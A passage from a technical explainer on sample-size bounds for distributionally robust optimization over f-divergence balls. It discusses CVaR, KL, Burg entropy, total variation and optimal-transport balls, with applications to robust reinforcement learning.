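up to logarithms. For Cressie–Read divergences, g⁻¹(y) grows like y^(1/(k−1)), so the missing-event term grows like (M/ε)^(1 + 1/(k−1)), which is (M/ε)^k*. Both bounds are then of order (M/ε)^max(k*, 2). Solving for the error gives n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), the rate of Duchi and Namkoong. Li's upper bound also behaves better for small balls. As ρ goes to 0 it grows only like log(1/ρ), whereas their factor c/(c − 1) grows like 1/ρ.

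For CVaR, g⁻¹ is always 1/α, and the upper bound becomes M²/(αε²). The first term of the general lower bound is too small by a factor of 1/α. Li closes this gap by using two error rates p below α. At these rates the CVaR is M · p/α, so any uncertainty about p is magnified by 1/α.

### Capping the weights

As mentioned earlier, the dual objective is too steep for standard theorems on sample averages. Li removes the steepness with a cap:

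1. **Cap the likelihood ratio.** Forbid weights above some number L. In any reweighting from the ball, the points with larger weights have total probability at most ρ/g(L), since each unit of probability there costs at least g(L). Cut those weights to L and hand the lost probability to the points with the smallest weights. Every changed weight moves closer to 1, so the result stays in the ball, and the expected loss falls by at most Mρ/g(L).
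2. **Bound the slopes.** The slope of the dual objective in η depends on the worst-case weights, so it is now at most L + 1. The slope in λ is at most 2LM/λ + ρ. Keeping λ above ε/(4ρ) bounds this as well, and raises the minimum by at most ε/4.
3. **Use a grid.** With bounded slopes, a finite grid of values for λ and η is enough, and an ordinary concentration inequality holds at each grid point.

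Choosing L = g⁻¹(4ρM/ε) keeps the loss from the cap below ε/4. The rate then depends on the inequality used in the last step. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest value of the objective, which is of order LM, and gives a sample size of order L²M²/ε². Bernstein's inequality uses the second moment. The objective is non-negative and its minimum is at most about M, so its second moment at the minimizer is at most of order LM², and the sample size drops to order LM²/ε².

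The last improvement comes from the ball's radius. At the optimum, the objective at each data point is at most 3M plus 2M times the point's weight under a reweighting inside the capped ball. The radius limits the mean square of these weights, usually much more tightly than L does. At k = 1.5, L is of order 1/ε², so the three versions give sample sizes of order 1/ε⁶, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε³, and only the third matches the lower bound.

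Li leaves the extension to learned models for later work. A finite cover should provide it for Lipschitz losses with d parameters, because the required sample size n grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. At k = 1.5, n would be of order d/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, compared with d^1.5/ε³ from Duchi and Namkoong's theorem.

### The exponential cost of KL balls

For KL, g(t) is log t − 1 + 1/t, and its inverse grows exponentially, so even very rare events can move the robust risk. For the two-valued loss with ρ = 0.1, an event of probability 5 × 10⁻⁵ moves the robust risk from 0 to 0.02, one of probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ moves it to 0.01, and one of probability 3.8 × 10⁻¹² moves it to 0.005.

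The table gives n = 1/p for ρ = 0.1, the sample size at which 37% of samples still miss the event:

| Shift in robust risk | Chi-square | k = 1.5 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,200 | 8,100 | 6 million |
| 0.005 | 8,400 | 54,000 | 260 billion |

For small shifts ε, the KL column is close to e^(1 + ρ/ε)/ε, so doubling the radius ρ increases it almost as much as halving ε. Inverting this relationship gives a worst-case error of roughly ρM/log n after n observations, so squaring the sample size only halves the error.

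Li describes the upper and lower bounds for KL as matching because both are exponential in ρM/ε, but the constants in the exponents differ, so the bounds can be far apart. For ρ = 0.1, M = 1 and an error of 0.01, the lower bound is about 800 observations and the upper bound, at 95% confidence, is about 5 × 10²⁶. The 6 million in the table lies between them and is probably a better guide.

Jeffreys divergence is the sum of ordinary KL and KL with its arguments reversed (Burg entropy). The sum still grows like log t, so making KL symmetric does not remove the exponential dependence.

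The polynomial KL bounds in reinforcement learning, such as those of Wang and colleagues, are consistent with this because they let the sample size depend on the smallest positive transition probability. Without a lower limit on that probability, the error for KL can fall as slowly as n^(−1/β), for any β of at least 2, even on a fixed problem, according to a 2020 result cited by Li and colleagues.

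### Why Burg entropy works with a shrinking radius

For Burg entropy, the divergence behind empirical likelihood, no sample size gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Empirical likelihood's confidence intervals still work because they estimate the ordinary risk, which an event of probability p changes by at most pM, where M is the maximum loss. An event that a sample of 1,000 is likely to miss has probability at most about 0.001, so it changes an error rate by at most about 0.001.

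The jump also disappears as the ball shrinks. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) bounds how much probability a Burg ball of radius r can move away from the observed points. The mean of their weights is at least the geometric mean, which is at least e^(−r) for every distribution in the ball, so unseen points can receive at most 1 − e^(−r). For a 95% interval with n = 1,000, the radius is 1.92/n on this scale, which gives a limit of 0.0019. At an error rate of 0.1, the interval extends about 0.019 on each side, so unseen points would hardly affect it.

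Kuhn and colleagues report that the worst case over a Burg ball of fixed radius r is an upper confidence bound on the ordinary expected loss of a single model, with a failure probability that falls like e^(−rn). For r = 0.01 and n = 1,000, e^(−rn) is about 0.00005. Asymptotically, no other bound with this failure rate is less conservative. Li's lower bound doesn't apply, because the target is again the ordinary expected loss.

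The guarantee can fail, though, when the learner uses the data to choose the model. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* constructs a one-parameter family of losses for which, with probability one, some parameter value makes the loss low at all n observed points but much higher on average. At that value, the true expected loss exceeds the worst-case expected loss over the ball. This can happen even with a single parameter if the losses vary too wildly with it. Covering-number and Lipschitz conditions rule out such variation.

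### Absolute continuity and total variation

A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Li's impossibility result depends on this condition. The robust risk jumps at p = 0 only because the ball then excludes every distribution that gives the event positive probability.

The generalised f-divergence drops the condition and adds g∞ for each unit of probability that Q puts where P has none. For KL, chi-square and every other divergence with unlimited growth, g∞ is infinite, so the ball stays the same. For total variation, g∞ is ½, so the ball becomes larger. The robust risk over this larger ball at p = 0 equals its limit as p falls to 0, which removes the jump. In the example with radius 0.1, the worst-case error rate is now p + 0.1 at p = 0 as well, and estimating it is no harder than estimating p.

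Li remarks that the capping argument then gives sample sizes that don't depend on P, even for divergences with bounded growth. The dual form stays the same apart from an extra constraint.

For total variation there is a formula that shows what the wider ball needs instead. The adversary removes probability ρ from the cases with the lowest losses and moves it to the highest loss available. With absolute continuity, the robust risk is

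(1 − ρ) · CVaR + ρ · (largest loss that has positive probability, or the limit of such losses),

where the CVaR averages over the worst fraction 1 − ρ of cases. A sample estimates the CVaR easily, but it can't reveal a largest loss that almost never occurs. In the wider ball, the largest loss anywhere in the space takes its place, and the user must know it. A classifier's error is never more than 1, so the second term is simply ρ. Squared error on an unbounded outcome has no largest value, and its robust risk over the wider ball is infinite at any positive radius.

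In reinforcement learning with a simulator, the learner can get the missing information by sampling from every state and estimating which one is worst. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, explicitly define the wider ball. Their dual form contains the lowest value over all states, including those the nominal model never reaches from the current state. They point out that earlier work on total variation used a definition that implicitly requires absolute continuity, and that the earlier results also hold for the wider ball.

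Li's lower bound shows that those results need the wider ball if they are to hold without depending on the smallest transition probability. Suppose an action either always leads to a state worth 10, or does so except for a 10⁻⁷ chance of reaching a state worth 0. With absolute continuity and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case value is 10 in the first case and 9 in the second. In the wider ball, it is 9 in both cases, to within a millionth.

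The wider ball causes a new difficulty when the learner has no simulator. Lu and colleagues construct a problem with two states in which the nominal environment keeps the learner in the good state. The adversary can move it to the bad state, but the learner never finds out during training which action is best there. Over K episodes of H steps, every algorithm has a regret of at least order ρHK on some version of this problem, so its average regret per episode does not shrink to zero as K grows.

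Their remedy is to assume that the lowest robust value is 0, for example because some state gives no reward and cannot be left. The adversary then sends the extra probability to a state where there is nothing left to learn, and the sample size is of order min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε². *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) proves, for finitely many states, that if such a state already has positive probability under the nominal model, some worst-case distribution stays within the nominal support. Requiring absolute continuity therefore does not change the worst-case value.

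### Moving the data as well as reweighting them

Another way past absolute continuity is to let the adversary alter data points. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study balls that combine both kinds of change. The divergence of Q from P is the smallest value, over all intermediate distributions R, of

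D_f(R‖P) + (cost of transporting R to Q).

The adversary reweights the data to get R and then moves the points to get Q. The dual replaces each point's loss with the maximum, over the positions it could move to, of the loss there minus λ times the transport cost. The usual f* formula then applies to these new losses.

The method comes from adversarial training, which prepares classifiers for deliberately altered inputs. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10%, and another 5% of inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that the adversary can move them across it without penalty. This transport raises the error rate to 15%. Reweighting within a chi-square ball of radius 0.1, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², then raises it to 31%. Without transport, the same reweighting raises the error rate from 10% to 23.4%.

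Birrell and Shen assume that the loss is bounded by some M and Lipschitz in the input, with the same constant for all labels and models, and that the inputs form a convex set. The adversary can't change labels but can move an input up to a distance δ without penalty. Moving it farther either incurs a penalty ψ that grows with the extra distance or is forbidden. The penalty makes large values of λ difficult to handle, and the dual allows any positive λ. They solve this by showing that, as λ grows, the altered losses approach those under a strict limit of δ. For a quadratic penalty ψ(t) = t² and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference is at most 1/(4λ).

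For transport without reweighting, the probability that the lowest empirical robust risk exceeds the lowest true robust risk by more than 2Dₙ + ε is at most exp(−2nε²/M²). The same bound applies to the probability that it falls below the true value by more than that amount. Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the losses and tends to 0 under suitable conditions. With M = 1 and n = 10,000, ε is about 0.012 at 95% confidence in each direction. These results cover both regression and classification.

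With reweighting added, the theorem covers classification only. A different complexity term replaces 2Dₙ, and the failure probability in each direction is at most

exp(−2nε²/M²) + exp(−2nε²/(Mb)²) + Σ exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²).

The sum runs over the classes, p_y is the share of class y, and p₀ is a constant below all these shares. The number b is the slope of f* at a fixed point. In both theorems the random part of the error falls like 1/√n, but the full rate also depends on how fast the complexity terms shrink. With high probability, a model that minimises the empirical robust risk also nearly minimises the true robust risk.

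The results include KL and are consistent with its exponential sample requirement, because the bound depends on the class shares, so it is not uniform over all distributions, and because the slope b for KL is an exponential that can be very large. The dual form suggests why the bound depends on class shares instead of the smallest probability. When λ is small and the penalty is finite, moving inputs adds almost no penalty, so every point in a class gets nearly the highest loss possible for that class, and rare inputs no longer matter, though rare classes do. If the smallest class has a 1% share and p₀ is 0.5%, its term in the sum is 0.61 at n = 10,000 and 0.007 at n = 100,000.
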